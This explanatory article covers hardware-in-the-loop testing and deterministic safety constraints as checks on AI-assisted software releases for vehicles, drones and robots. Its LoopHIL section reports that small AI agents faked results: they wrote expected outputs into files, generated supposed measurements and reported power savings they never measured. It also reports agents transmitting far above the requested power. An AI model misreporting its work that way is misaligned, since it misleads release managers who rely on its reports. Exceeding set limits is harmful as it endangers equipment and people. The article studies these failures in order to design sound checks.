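# Hardware-in-the-loop testing and deterministic safety constraints as checks on AI-assisted deployment decisions

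## What decision is being checked, and what are the two checks?

Hardware-in-the-loop testing and deterministic safety constraints are two engineering methods for preventing faulty software from making a machine cause harm. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, engineers connect the machine's real controller to a simulation of the machine and observe how it behaves before they release the software. Deterministic safety constraints are fixed limits on what the machine may do, which apply regardless of commands from the rest of the software. Both methods are older than the AI systems that now write, review and recommend software for cars, drones and warehouse robots.

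Such machines are cyber-physical systems, in which software senses and controls a physical process. *Framework for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), by a group that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) convened, defines them more broadly as "smart systems that include engineered interacting networks of physical and computational components". Its examples include autonomous vehicles, robots, intelligent buildings and medical devices. Engineers call the physical process the plant, and also use that word for the mathematical model that replaces it in a test. Conventional control software follows rules that people wrote, while a learned component gets its behaviour from training on data. Examples of learned components include a neural network that detects obstacles in a camera image and a language model that turns an order into a route.

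A person can ignore a chatbot's wrong answer, but a machine's wrong movement has usually happened by the time anyone notices it. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu et al., 2026) describes a robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian across a San Francisco street. Its perception software had misclassified the situation, so its planning software began to pull over instead of keeping the car still.

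### Release decisions and command decisions

An accident of that kind involves two deployment decisions. A release decision puts a software version onto machines, and a command decision carries out one proposed action on one machine, such as opening a valve or speeding up to 3 m/s. Pulling over was a command decision, but someone had made a release decision earlier by putting that version of the perception software on the car. A release affects every machine that receives the version but leaves hours or weeks for tests, while a command affects one machine and may leave a fraction of a second to check it.

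At vehicle makers, release managers make a "go" or "no-go" decision on whether software moves to the next stage of development. *GoNoGo* (Khoee, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes these stages as levels of integration, each with its own tests and criteria. The managers study the results before deciding. After trials on a closed track, the decision can be whether a vehicle may drive on open roads. A release gate is a rule that a version must satisfy before it moves to the next stage. As an example of a fault that a gate should stop, *GateLens* (Khoee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an anti-lock brake module that delays the brake signal by 200 milliseconds, when the limit is 100.

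### Where AI enters

A deployment decision is AI-assisted when an AI system writes the change, scores its risk, chooses its tests or recommends the outcome.

*Generation and Verification* (Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for writing safety-critical automotive code, which nine developers at the supplier AUMOVIO tried for two weeks. It has one tool that generates functions, one that edits them and one that verifies code against a set of coding rules. Most coding agents decide for themselves when to run a check. Here the developers could also run the verification tool directly on any code, including their own, and they reported using it more than the other two. The reasoning behind the design is that a check the agent can skip is unreliable, and that the model that wrote the code is badly placed to judge whether it needs scrutiny. This reasoning applies well beyond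 cars.

Companies have begun to score the risk of code changes automatically because there is too much code for people to review. At Meta, the number of changes per developer rose by 51% in a year, and human-submitted changes roughly doubled in size. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) attributes over 80% of that growth to AI agents. A learned model gives every change at Meta a risk score, and those that score low enough can go in without human review if they also pass an AI reviewer and a set of deterministic checks. In one example setting, flagging 10% of changes catches 60% of those that later cause an incident and misses the rest. Changes on the automated route caused incidents at one fiftieth the rate of other changes, partly because the route admits only changes that already look harmless. Meta's code also runs mostly online services, where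 engineers can quickly roll back a bad change.

Test time is also limited. *An Empirical Evaluation of White-box and Black-box Test Case Prioritization Techniques* (Arrieta, 2025) cites a study in which 20 realistic simulated test cases took about 8.2 hours, so someone has to choose which tests to run. *FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) describes a language model trained to do part of this work. The model takes an ordinary driving scenario and a fault, such as lost camera frames, and writes a test that combines them. For lost frames, the driving software's success rates in the generated tests were mostly within four percentage points of its rates in tests that engineers had built by hand. The exception was the hardest condition, overtaking with 10% of frames missing, where the software succeeded in 62% of the generated runs and 55% of the hand-built ones. A release manager who had only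 the generated tests would have seen the higher success rate. *Vision Language Model-based Testing of Industrial Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports work with the Spanish maker PAL Robotics on robots for warehouses and offices. A model that reads both images and text generates human behaviour meant to make a simulated robot break a safety requirement, such as keeping its distance from people. A person first checks the model's description of the building for errors.

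AI has moved closest to the verdict itself by reading test results. *LLM Ensemble Fault Classification for Automotive HiL Validation* (2026) uses a group of language models to classify faults in validation data. Khoee and colleagues built GoNoGo to answer release managers' questions about test records, and they tried it on a table of 55,000 records. Their later system, GateLens, cut analysis time by more than 80% at an automotive company. The manager still decides in both cases, but a manager who reads a short table drawn from that many records depends heavily on the system that produced it.

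One model may do several of these jobs. If it is wrong about how obstacles look under warehouse lighting, it can write the mistake into the code, omit the test case that would reveal it, and then report that every test passed. When several checks fail at once for the same reason, engineers call it a common-cause failure.

### The bench and the constraints

In a hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) test, the real controller hardware runs in real time with a simulated plant, the physical system it is meant to control. The controller's commands change the simulation, which sends new sensor signals back. Engineers call this set-up a bench. They use it before release, and it can cover only the situations that a person or an AI system chose to run on it.

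A deterministic safety constraint is a fixed, explicit rule that always gives the same result for the same input and can block or replace an action. Generative AI does not guarantee the same output for the same input. *Agentic Pipelines in Embedded Software Engineering* (2026) lists this non-determinism among the traits that conflict with embedded development, which depends on verification, traceability and reproducibility.

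Constraints apply both during operation and at the release gate. During operation, they limit commands, for example by setting a maximum speed in an aisle or a minimum distance from people. The states or actions they allow make up the safety envelope. Runtime assurance means monitoring an untrusted controller as it works and correcting or replacing commands that risk breaching the envelope. The replacement often comes from a backup controller, a simple, well-analysed program that takes over when the monitor rejects the main controller. At the release gate, constraints apply to versions. For example, a rule might block the release of a version if its reaction time, measured on the bench, exceeds 0.1 s.

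*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) separates test evidence from the layer that intervenes during operation, but testing also helps set the thresholds at which that layer intervenes. An error in bench testing can therefore put a wrong threshold into the constraint, so the two checks are less separate than their timing suggests.

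The bench is one stage in a longer sequence. The first four rows below follow Arrieta, and the last follows *A Step-by-Step Guide to Creating a Robust Autonomous Drone Testing Pipeline* (Jiang, Deng and colleagues, 2025).

| Stage | Control software | Computer it runs on | Machine and surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-in-the-loop | Simulated: a model of the software | Ordinary computer | Simulated |
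| Software-in-the-loop (SIL) | Real code | Ordinary computer | Simulated |
| Processor-in-the-loop | Real code, compiled for the final processor | Real processor | Simulated |
| Hardware-in-the-loop (HIL) | Real code with its drivers and operating system | Real control unit | Simulated in real time |
| Controlled field test | Real code with its drivers and operating system | Real control unit | Real machine in an enclosed or restricted space |

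A software-in-the-loop test can show that the code makes the right decision, but not that the decision arrives on time, because an ordinary computer has different timing from the machine's control unit. The processor stage is mainly for finding faults that the compiler introduces, and Arrieta notes that teams often skip it. Those faults must then be found on the bench, among everything else that is new there. For drones, a controlled field test means flying in a laboratory or warehouse with nets, tethers or motion-capture cameras before any flight in the open. Jiang and colleagues add that many commercial drone developers skip the earlier stages and test only in real flights because they lack time, money or equipment.

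### A warehouse vehicle

Suppose a driverless vehicle carries goods through a warehouse at 3 m/s, about jogging pace. It detects obstacles 2.0 m away, reacts in 0.1 s, and brakes at 3 m/s². An AI agent has rewritten the vehicle's perception software, which turns sensor data into a list of obstacles and their distances. The agent reports that its tests passed and recommends releasing the new software to the whole fleet.

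Whether the vehicle can stop in time depends on its stopping distance:

d = vt + v²/(2a)

Here v is the speed, t the reaction time and a the braking deceleration. The first term, 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 m, is the distance the vehicle travels before the brakes act. The second is the distance it travels while braking. Stopping from 3 m/s at 3 m/s² takes one second at an average speed of 1.5 m/s, so this distance is 1.5 m. The total is 1.8 m, so the vehicle stops 0.2 m short of the obstacle.

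That small margin is gone if the new software takes 0.17 s instead of 0.1 s. At 0.2 s, the same delay as in the GateLens illustration, the stopping distance is 2.1 m and the vehicle hits the obstacle. It also hits the obstacle if the software first detects it at 1.7 m, or if a dusty floor cuts braking to 2.6 m/s². A score for how accurately the software recognises obstacles would not reflect the delay or the dust. Zheng and colleagues make the general point that one model's strong benchmark results do not establish that the whole system behaves correctly.

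An added constraint makes the vehicle brake fully whenever the nearest reported obstacle is within its stopping distance. This rule is deterministic, but it can still be wrong. If a pallet is 1.5 m away and the perception software reports it at 2.5 m, the rule will wrongly let the vehicle drive on every time it receives that input. Lee (2021), in *Determinism*, stresses that determinism is a property of models, not of physical systems, and that it depends on how the inputs are defined. Here the input is the pallet's reported distance, not the actual one. The rule's settings can also be wrong. If someone entered a deceleration of 3 m/s² for a dry floor, the rule will still calculate a stopping distance of 1.8 m on a wet floor, where braking at 2 m/s² would require 2.55 m.

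Zinovyeva and colleagues had the same problem with rules for code. Their automatic checkers, which match fixed text patterns, rated the AI-generated C code above code that AUMOVIO's engineers had written and shipped. The researchers attribute this to how the checkers score code rather than to better code, and they recommend established analysis tools for production use.

"Redundant" can also mislead, since in ordinary English it means superfluous. SEBoK, a systems-engineering reference, defines redundancy in *Redundancy (glossary)* (2025) as extra components that do the same or a similar job to prevent failures or recover from them. Electropedia's *redundancy* (2014), from the vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, is stricter and requires that any one of the elements, identical or diverse, be able to do the job whatever the state of the others. The bench and the constraint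 do not meet that stricter standard, because a bench cannot stop a vehicle in an aisle and a braking rule cannot reveal before release that the new software is slow.

The two checks can still be redundant for a particular error, meaning that one can catch it after the other misses it. For example, if the new perception software slows to 0.2 s when the aisle is crowded, a bench test with a crowded aisle would expose the delay. If nobody ran that test, a rule that slows the vehicle whenever perception results arrive late could still prevent the collision. The misplaced pallet is a harder case, because the braking rule relies on the incorrect report, and the bench test helps only if its simulation includes a similar pallet. Which of the AI's errors does each check catch, and which pass both?

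## How does a hardware-in-the-loop test work?

A test bench can expose slow software because the simulated machine keeps moving while the real controller computes. For the warehouse vehicle, the controller is the same model of on-board computer that will drive it, running the new perception software. A second computer simulates the wheels, the brakes, the floor and the pallets.

### One cycle of the simulation

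The two computers exchange signals in a repeating cycle:

1. The plant model calculates where the vehicle is and how fast it is moving. With a time step of 1 ms, a vehicle travelling at 3 m/s moves 3 mm per step.
2. Interface electronics turn those numbers into the signals that real sensors would send, such as voltages, pulses from a wheel sensor or messages on the vehicle's data network.
3. The controller reads the signals and computes its commands, as it would in the warehouse.
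4. The interface electronics measure the controller's outputs, for example the voltage on the brake line.
5. The plant model applies the measured command and calculates the next state.

A step typically lasts 0.1 to 1 ms for cars and aircraft, according to IEEE's overview *Hardware-in-the-loop simulation*. The controller usually runs more slowly than the plant model. In *Vehicle Drift Emergence* (2026), which tests a controller that learns to make a car drift, the model advances every 5 ms and the controller sends a command every 50 ms, or once every ten steps. If the warehouse controller needs 0.2 s to react, the simulated vehicle moves 3 mm in each of 200 steps, a total of 0.6 m, before the brakes act.

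That distance is correct only if the plant model runs in real time. The calculation, input and output, and hardware latency must fit inside one time step, as MathWorks' *Estimate Computation Costs* explains for users of its simulation tools. Engineers leave some slack. For a bench that tests protection equipment for power grids, *Pre-Fault Voltage Discrimination and Time-Domain Protection for Distribution Networks with Inverter-Based Resources* (2026) reports a theoretical minimum step of 8.82 µs and an actual step of 10.5 µs.

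When the model misses its deadline, simulated time falls behind the controller's clock. If every 1 ms step took 2 ms to compute, the simulation would advance only 0.1 s during the controller's 0.2 s reaction time. The simulated vehicle would roll 0.3 m instead of 0.6 m in that time, so the bench would record a stopping distance of 1.8 m and the slow software would pass the test.

Some tools guard against overruns. The bench maker dSPACE (2016) documents that its real-time application stops with an error message after one. Without such a stop, the results can look normal and be wrong. *Multi-UAV Tracking Evaluation Using 5G Uplink Signals* (2026) describes a radio emulator that took 6,320 µs to do work that had to finish within 625 µs. Measurements meant to come 0.64 s apart arrived every 10.9 s. This slowdown, caused by the workstation, dominated the scores for tracking several drones at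 once, so the scores were a poor measure of the sensor.

One purpose of the test is to find late commands from the controller. When a command is late, the drift bench keeps applying the previous one to the simulated car until a new one arrives.

### Putting a camera on the bench

Interface electronics can imitate a wheel sensor with a train of pulses. A camera that feeds a neural network is much harder to imitate, and each of the usual methods leaves something out.

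The oldest approach is to point the real camera at a screen that shows the simulated scene, which keeps the lens, image sensor and cable in the test. Marc Haselhoff of IPG Automotive, which sells equipment for the rival method of injecting images, told the conference organiser AutoSens that a screen works surprisingly well for many functional tests. But a screen cannot reproduce the contrast of real sunlight. Its pixels also take time to change, so one object can briefly appear as several and trigger unnecessary braking. If the screen and camera are not synchronised, a single camera frame can contain pieces of two or three images.

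Image injection skips the screen and the camera and feeds image data straight into the control unit. The lens and sensor then become part of the simulation, along with any faults they might have. The test-equipment maker NI notes in *Closing a Critical Coverage Gap in ADAS/AD Camera Validation* that a vision control unit must monitor its image sensor and give up control safely if the sensor fails, and that an ordinary injection bench does not test this. Cameras also exchange settings and status messages with the control unit, and Auto Innovations notes that a bench has to imitate this traffic too for the test to be realistic.

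Injected images also have to produce the right distances. *Autonomous Driving Monocular Camera Calibration Based on Camera Raw Data Injection* (2022) compared the distances a camera system measured on the bench with those it measured in a real vehicle, and found an average similarity above 90% for objects in the nearest three lanes. That may be enough for motorway driving, but for a pallet 2.0 m away, a 10% error is 0.2 m, which is the warehouse vehicle's entire margin.

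Neural networks can also respond to differences that people hardly notice. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AETHER*, rebuilt recorded drives as three-dimensional scenes and ran existing driving software in them. The detection score of one system, UniAD, was 0.38 on the real images and 0.27 on rendered versions of the same views (a perfect score is 1). It fell to 0.24 when the viewpoint moved 3 m off the recorded path. The experiment ran in software, but if a test bench injected those images, the driving system would also miss some obstacles because of the rendering. Li and colleagues therefore mark each moment of a run as trustworthy only while the vehicle is close enough to the recorded path that detection doesn't get much worse.

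Replaying a recording requires no rendering, and the images are real. But the recording cannot respond to the controller. If the warehouse vehicle brakes, the recorded pallet keeps approaching at the original speed. A replay can therefore show that the new software takes 0.2 s to react, but the stopping distance has to come from a calculation or another test. Practitioners quoted in *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025) say that without feedback they can hardly measure how a perception error affects the rest of the system. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco used replay on a car's own computers mainly to check whether their image and laser-scanner disturbances could run in real time. Some disturbances that looked mild on recorded data caused lane departures or collisions when the car drove itself.

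A simulation can combine a moving viewpoint with recorded traffic, but the evidence conflicts on how this skews the results. Li and colleagues found that replayed traffic inflates the total number of collisions but understates the number that the tested vehicle causes. In *SinD 2.0* (2026), a study of road junctions, driving software did much worse when other road users reacted to it, and even the most stable controller collided in 29.6% of runs. The two tests differ in their traffic models and roads. An engineer cannot apply a standard correction to results from replayed traffic, because even the direction of the error varies.

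### Breaking things on purpose

A bench lets engineers cause faults that would be dangerous or hard to repeat on a moving machine. They can disconnect a sensor wire, short it to another, or make a simulated sensor send an impossible value, while recording the controller's internal signals and the state of the plant together. *Shaping the Future of Mobility with Innovative Power Tailgate Testing Solutions* (More, Ghanwat and colleagues, 2026) describes a bench for powered car tailgates that also lowers the supply voltage and applies heavy electrical loads. A voltage dip can restart one part of a controller while the others keep running.

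Camera faults need more preparation. The toolkit in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) alters images to simulate a cracked lens, dirt on the protective window or distortion from poor calibration, and can also remove the lower half of the image. It records the random seeds used for each fault, so engineers can test a software fix on exactly the same damaged images.

Late data also counts as a fault. Yuan and Kurdahi delay the timestamps on camera images and count a frame as lost once the delay exceeds the perception model's tolerance. They also flip individual bits in the processor's registers while the driving software runs. Flips in the control program, which steers and brakes, did more damage than flips in perception, probably because no later stage can correct them.

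A stale message is harder to notice than a missing one, since it can arrive on time with a plausible value. If a machine is approaching an obstacle at 3 m/s, a distance reading that is 0.1 s old is 0.3 m too long. The usual defence is to timestamp every value and reject values above a certain age. A bench can test this defence only if it simulates the messages in enough detail. *A packet-level digital hardware twin for commissioning megahertz diagnostic edge AI* (2026), on AI for fusion reactors, points out that in many demonstrations the AI hardware receives a block of already synchronised data, which omits several failures likely in practice. The paper's simulator sends individual packets with counters. When the data stream ends, the recorded age of the last value rises and the stale-data rule takes effect.

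An update can fail before the new software runs. Khare, Karle and Subramaniam (2026), in *Development of HIL Based Methodology for Over-The-Air Updates Validation*, send the update to the real control unit on the bench and test installation, security checks and the return to the old version. For the warehouse fleet, an obvious test is to cut the power halfway through installation. The vehicle should restart with one complete version, old or new, or remain stationary.

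### Deciding whether a run has passed

"No collision" is a poor pass criterion on its own, because it treats a vehicle that stops 20 cm from a pallet the same as one that stops 2 cm away. A margin is more informative. For the warehouse vehicle it can be the detection distance minus the stopping distance:

m = D − (vt + v²/(2a))

Here D is the distance at which the software detects the obstacle, and v, t and a are speed, reaction time and deceleration, as before. The software passes if the margin is positive and fails if it is negative. In a run with many obstacles, the smallest margin counts, since one collision is enough to fail the run. Yuan and Kurdahi likewise record the clearance between vehicles and the number of near-collisions, as well as whether the manoeuvre succeeded. *RECAST* (2026) uses the lowest predicted time to collision, and found that the same driving software gave different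 outcomes depending on how the simulator drew the other road users.

The table applies the formula to the AI agent's update, with a detection distance of 2.0 m. The update raises the reaction time from 0.1 s to 0.2 s, but only on the vehicle's real processor.

| | Old version on the bench | Update in a software test | Update on the bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | 0.1 s, measured | 0.1 s, assumed | 0.2 s, measured |
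| Distance before braking | 0.3 m | 0.3 m | 0.6 m |
| Braking distance | 1.5 m | 1.5 m | 1.5 m |
| Stopping distance | 1.8 m | 1.8 m | 2.1 m |
| Margin | +0.2 m | +0.2 m | −0.1 m |

With the update, the vehicle is still moving at about 0.8 m/s when it reaches the pallet. The software test gives 1.8 m because it still uses the old version's reaction time. Many software tests have no independent clock to check that setting against. In *Rumoca* (2026), for instance, a simulated drone advances in lock-step with its autopilot software, 250 steps a second. This makes runs repeatable, but if a simulation waits for its controller at each step, the simulated machine stands still while the controller computes, and a delay does not increase the distance travelled.

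Rearranging the formula gives the longest reaction time the vehicle can afford:

t = (D − v²/(2a)) / v

At 3 m/s and a detection distance of 2.0 m, the vehicle has 0.167 s to react. If a dark pallet becomes visible only at 1.7 m, the limit falls to 0.067 s. At 2 m/s and 2.0 m, it rises to 0.67 s. A single fixed limit is therefore too loose for some situations and needlessly strict for others. *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (2026) handles this by computing a new deadline from the conditions at each request. Its test bench, which connects a driving simulator to real security hardware, then compares the measured response time with that deadline.

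Engineers also need to time the whole control loop, because timing only one part can hide missed deadlines. *Quantile-Based Command-Reserve MPC for Current-Command Gimbal Pointing* (2026) reports on a controller for a motorised pointing mount, with 10 ms for each cycle. Its optimisation program never took longer than 2.8 ms, but the full loop, which also reads sensors, runs a neural network and sends messages, took up to 44 ms and overran in 100 of 12,588 cycles.

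Occasional overruns are easy to miss in a short test campaign. If 0.8% of the vehicle's reactions were too slow, independently of each other, and each run contained one emergency stop, then 50 runs would have about a two-in-three chance of containing no slow reaction. Bench time limits how many runs a team can add. Yuan and Kurdahi allow 12 minutes per run, including set-up, so 1,000 runs take 200 hours. Logging the reaction time in every cycle, whether or not there is an obstacle, helps because each run then yields thousands of measurements rather than one.

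### Errors that come from the bench

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a review of 235 studies, describes how a simulation can give false confidence if it is gentler than reality, or false alarms if it is harsher.

Interface delay can make a safe version fail or an unsafe one pass. If the bench's electronics add 70 ms to the old software's reaction time of 0.1 s, the stopping distance comes out at 2.01 m and a safe version fails. An unsafe version can pass if image injection bypasses a camera that takes 30 ms to capture and send each picture. A version with a true reaction time of 0.19 s needs 2.07 m to stop, but the bench measures 0.16 s and gives 1.98 m. Engineers can correct for a constant delay once they have measured it, but a delay that depends on how busy the test computer is causes more trouble. In *Separating Decision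 Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026), an AI model had 400 ms to judge each part on a simulated conveyor. At one setting, the same model gave 7.3% of its answers late when the computer ran four simulations at once, and 0.2 to 0.4% when the computer ran one at a time.

Delay becomes a physical hazard when real power flows through the bench. A controller's wires carry only small signals, but testing a battery charger or a motor drive takes real voltage and current. In this arrangement, called power hardware-in-the-loop, an amplifier applies the simulated voltage to the device, a sensor measures the resulting current, and the simulation uses that current to calculate the next voltage. These steps take time, so each correction arrives later than it would over a direct wire, where the two sides would settle almost at once.

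For a simple circuit of resistances, the effect of a small voltage error follows from the ratio of the simulated resistance to the device's resistance. An error e changes the current by e divided by the device's resistance. The simulation multiplies that change by its own resistance and returns it as a new error of opposite sign:

new error = −(simulated resistance / device resistance) × old error

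Over ten round trips, the error shrinks to about a tenth of its size with a ratio of 0.8 and grows sixfold with a ratio of 1.2, even though the circuit that the bench imitates would be stable. *Operational Range of Several Interface Algorithms for Different Power Hardware-In-The-Loop Setups* (2017) calculates a limit of 1 for the simplest interface. Its laboratory runs, which used a filter, stayed stable up to a ratio of about 1.5 before excessive distortion shut the device down. A stronger filter raised the calculated limit to 3.13 but also removed part of the signal that the test was supposed to measure.

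In a study of how to improve such interfaces, Braun, Mader and colleagues (2025) estimate the delay around the loop at about two simulation steps under good conditions. They add a Smith predictor, a control-theory method that uses a model of the device to predict and cancel the effect of the delay. This raised the gain margin, the factor by which the loop's amplification can grow before the loop becomes unstable, from about one to three. The method tolerates only limited errors in the model, so engineers need to know a good deal about the device before they test it.

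A stable test bench can still be inaccurate. *Power Hardware-in-the-loop Interfacing via H∞ Model Matching* (Eid, Meagher and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two goals: making the simulated and real sides agree on voltage and current, and making both match what a direct connection would produce. Only the second goal rules out both sides agreeing on a wrong value. The effect of delay on accuracy depends on the set-up. In the one studied in *Hardware-Based Microgrid Coupled to Real-Time Simulated Power Grids* (2024), delay barely affected accuracy, while distorted signals visibly did.

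The plant model is the hardest part of the bench to check with the bench itself. Engineers usually fit it to data from normal operation, because that is the data they have, and then use it to simulate emergencies. They also simplify it to meet the time step or to suit the available software. The grid-protection bench represents its current sensors as simple multipliers, which its developers describe as common practice. A real current transformer can saturate and understate the current during a severe fault, which is the condition protection equipment is meant to handle. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) describes a hypothetical robot arm that passes many simulated tests and then makes unsafe contact in reality, because the simulation had an idealised gripper and a clock without jitter. A bench with the real controller would replace the idealised clock with a real one, but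 the simulated gripper would still be idealised.

Agreement between two tests does not show that a model is accurate if both tests use it. In *Vehicle Drift Emergence*, the bench and an ordinary desktop simulation gave closely matching results, with the longest drift on lap 12 lasting 0.60 s in both. Both used the same car model and the same friction value, which the controller also used. The match is good evidence that the controller works on time, but it does not show how the controller would perform on a road with less grip. The warehouse bench has the same weakness if its simulated vehicle brakes at 3 m/s² on every floor. To fix this, someone has to brake a real vehicle on a wet floor and enter the measured deceleration into the model.

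## What faults does real hardware reveal that AI systems and simulation miss?

Firmware, the software that runs directly on a machine's control chips, can compile without an error and still fail on the machine. A pin may work the opposite way round, a message may arrive late, or a timer may run slightly fast. An AI agent writing firmware in a text terminal learns of such faults only if something measures them and returns the result as text. Experiments published in 2025 and 2026 used real hardware, simulation or both to supply those measurements. Hardware tests exposed faults that simulation missed, but simulation also exposed faults that had not shown up in hundreds of real flights or, in one case, on a physical circuit board.

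### Six AI models at a radio bench

*LoopHIL* (Shah, Sara and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on radio links, which work only if several devices have compatible settings for frequency, power, timing and packet format. The hardest kind is backscatter, in which a low-power tag sends data by reflecting a steady wave, called the carrier, from a separate radio. The tag switches its antenna to reflect the carrier in a pattern, which a third device receives. If the tag's timer is off by half a percent, its code compiles and runs normally, but the receiver rejects the packets and the cause can't be seen from any single device.

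The researchers gave four tasks to six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, two of them large, two medium and two small. Each model attempted each task once in each of two conditions, which makes 24 runs per condition. In the baseline, the model worked in its maker's ordinary coding agent, with the radio hardware attached to the computer. In the other condition it could reach the hardware only through LoopHIL, which adds several things at once:

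- ready-made tools for operating each device
- instruments that return measured values, such as a frequency, instead of raw samples
- short notes by radio experts
- a sequence of automatic checks that stops at the first failure and names the device at fault
- limits in code on power, frequency and transmission time

A run counted as complete only if it passed an independent check. The check decoded the agent's recording with separate software and confirmed that the radio had made it. For the last task, the check also compared the agent's log with the receiver's own output.

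| Task | Completed in the baseline | Completed with LoopHIL |
|---|---|---|
| Transmit a plain carrier | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Send data packets from one radio to another | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Send data packets through the tag | 3 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Send packets through the tag to a commercial receiver | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| All tasks | 13 of 24 | 19 of 24 |
| Unsupported claims of success | 7 | 4 |

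All the unsupported claims came from the two small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. In the baseline, they wrote the expected result into the output file, reported values that no measurement could produce, or generated the supposed measurement in software. A release gate that relied on the agents' own reports would have counted 20 successes instead of 13 in the baseline, and 23 instead of 19 with LoopHIL. The real radio on the desk did not prevent unsupported claims in the baseline because nothing forced the agents to use it.

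Six runs changed from failure to success with LoopHIL, and none changed the other way. If LoopHIL made no difference, six changes in the same direction would happen about once in 32 tries, so the improvement is probably real, but its cause is less clear. The paper's abstract attributes it to hardware-in-the-loop testing, but both conditions had the hardware attached. LoopHIL changed the tools, notes, checks and limits together, and one run per model and task is not enough to separate their effects. Four of the six extra successes came on the last task, where LoopHIL's tools meant the models didn't have to configure the commercial receiver from scratch. Part of the gain may therefore come from an easier job rather than better feedback.

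In a follow-up test, the researchers repeated the third task with a logic analyser, an instrument that records the signal on the tag's output pin. With LoopHIL, every model used it and completions rose from four to five. In the baseline, only two models recorded anything with it, and completions fell from three to two. One baseline model found that the tag's processor was not running and blamed the wiring. These changes of one run each are weak evidence, but they fit the main result that an instrument helps an agent that can operate it and interpret the reading.

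The most worrying fault appeared on the easiest task, where models without LoopHIL transmitted the carrier at up to about 19 dB above the requested power. That is a factor of about 80, so a model could transmit about 80 milliwatts when the task called for 1. A test that checks only whether the signal arrives would miss this fault, since a stronger carrier arrives even more reliably. With LoopHIL, every run kept to the requested power because code checks each command before it reaches a device. This protection depends on the firmware declaring its settings correctly, since the code relies on them.

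LoopHIL's checks could pass a link that did not work. They decode the tag's signal with a laboratory radio, whose decoder tolerates more timing error than the commercial receiver, a CC1310 chip. A tag with a slightly wrong timer can therefore pass the checks without getting any packets through to the chip. For this reason, Shah and colleagues graded completion separately from these checks.

When the last task gained a second goal, reducing the tag's power consumption, completions with LoopHIL fell from five of six to one, below the baseline's two. The extra work used up time, and each power-saving change could shift the tag's timing. In one run, the receiver stopped decoding after the agent changed how the chip sends its data, and the agent had to undo the change. In three runs, the agent reported power figures it had never measured, and in another it reported a saving although the power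 had risen.

Any bench that replaces a real part with one that tolerates more errors can miss faults. If the warehouse bench accepts slightly malformed messages on the vehicle's network that the real brake unit rejects, the update will pass on the bench but the vehicle will not brake.

### Testing firmware on an emulated chip

Radio benches are expensive, and each can serve only one agent at a time. Two recent benchmarks replace the circuit board with an emulator, a program that imitates a chip closely enough to run code compiled for it.

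*Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development* (García-Carrasco et al., 2026) tested seven models on writing controllers for five simulated processes, such as filling a tank or regulating a pressure vessel with a door. Each model attempted each process three times at each of four feedback levels, for a total of 420 runs. The firmware ran on an emulated ESP32, a common microcontroller, and exchanged lines of text with the simulated process. For example, the process might send "SENSE LEVEL 25" and the firmware answer "ACT PUMP ON".

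This set-up grades control logic well. In the simplest task, the pump must start below a level of 30, stop above 80 and keep its last state in between. It must also stop if no valid reading arrives for a second. An agent can test both thresholds successfully but overlook the middle range or the timeout. Hidden tests then reveal the error. When the models had to judge for themselves whether their work was ready, GPT-5.4 passed 14 of 15 runs and the smallest model passed none. These models are older than the ones at the radio bench, so the pass rates are out of date.

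The method's limits come from its text interface and will not go out of date. A real controller reads a voltage from the level sensor and switches a relay. The benchmark deliberately leaves out this electrical layer, so it cannot catch firmware that switches the wrong pin. García-Carrasco and colleagues name other effects that only real hardware can fully show, including jitter in sensor readings, communication delays, start-up behaviour and the action of the watchdog, a timer that restarts a chip when its program hangs.

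*EmbedGym* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes part of the electrical layer in its simulation. It emulates four microcontrollers, runs the same compiled file that would go onto the real board, and connects the microcontrollers to models of 41 components, a circuit simulator and virtual wireless networks. Agents can change a sensor's value, press a button or read a component's state while the program runs. Eight AI models attempted 598 tasks at three levels of access, for a total of 14,352 runs. When the agents could only compile their code, 99.7% of the programs compiled, but about a fifth of those failed when they ran.

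One task involved a sensor that switches between measuring ultraviolet and ordinary light. The agent's firmware wrote the wrong control bit, so the sensor never entered ultraviolet mode and that reading was always zero, which is a plausible value indoors. The fault became apparent only when the agent set the simulated ultraviolet level to 1,500 and the reading stayed at zero. Real hardware would not reveal this kind of fault without a deliberate test either, because a physical board on a desk would show the same zero unless someone shone an ultraviolet lamp on it.

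Overall, letting agents read the program's printed output raised the pass rate from 79.9% to only 80.8%, because the extra information led them to break almost as many programs as they fixed. Letting them change the inputs as well raised the rate to 89.1%. Of 501 remaining failures, 43% involved a fault already visible in the agent's own test output, and in another 35% the agent had tried only normal inputs. More realistic hardware would not have helped with either group.

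Zhao and colleagues then loaded 60 of the programs onto physical boards, 30 that had passed in emulation and 30 that had failed. The results matched those from emulation for 59 programs. All 30 that had passed in emulation also worked on the boards, but a sample this small cannot rule out a true failure rate of nearly one in ten.

In the one case where the emulator and the physical board disagreed, the board's result was misleading. The program read only two axes of a compass chip that, according to its datasheet, withholds new readings until the program has read all three. The heading froze at its first value in the emulator, which follows the datasheet. The program appeared to work on the board because the board had a compatible clone of the chip that does not enforce this rule. A team that tested only on that board would have released firmware that fails on any machine with the original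 chip. Bench tests cover only the components on the bench, and a fleet assembled over several years may contain others.

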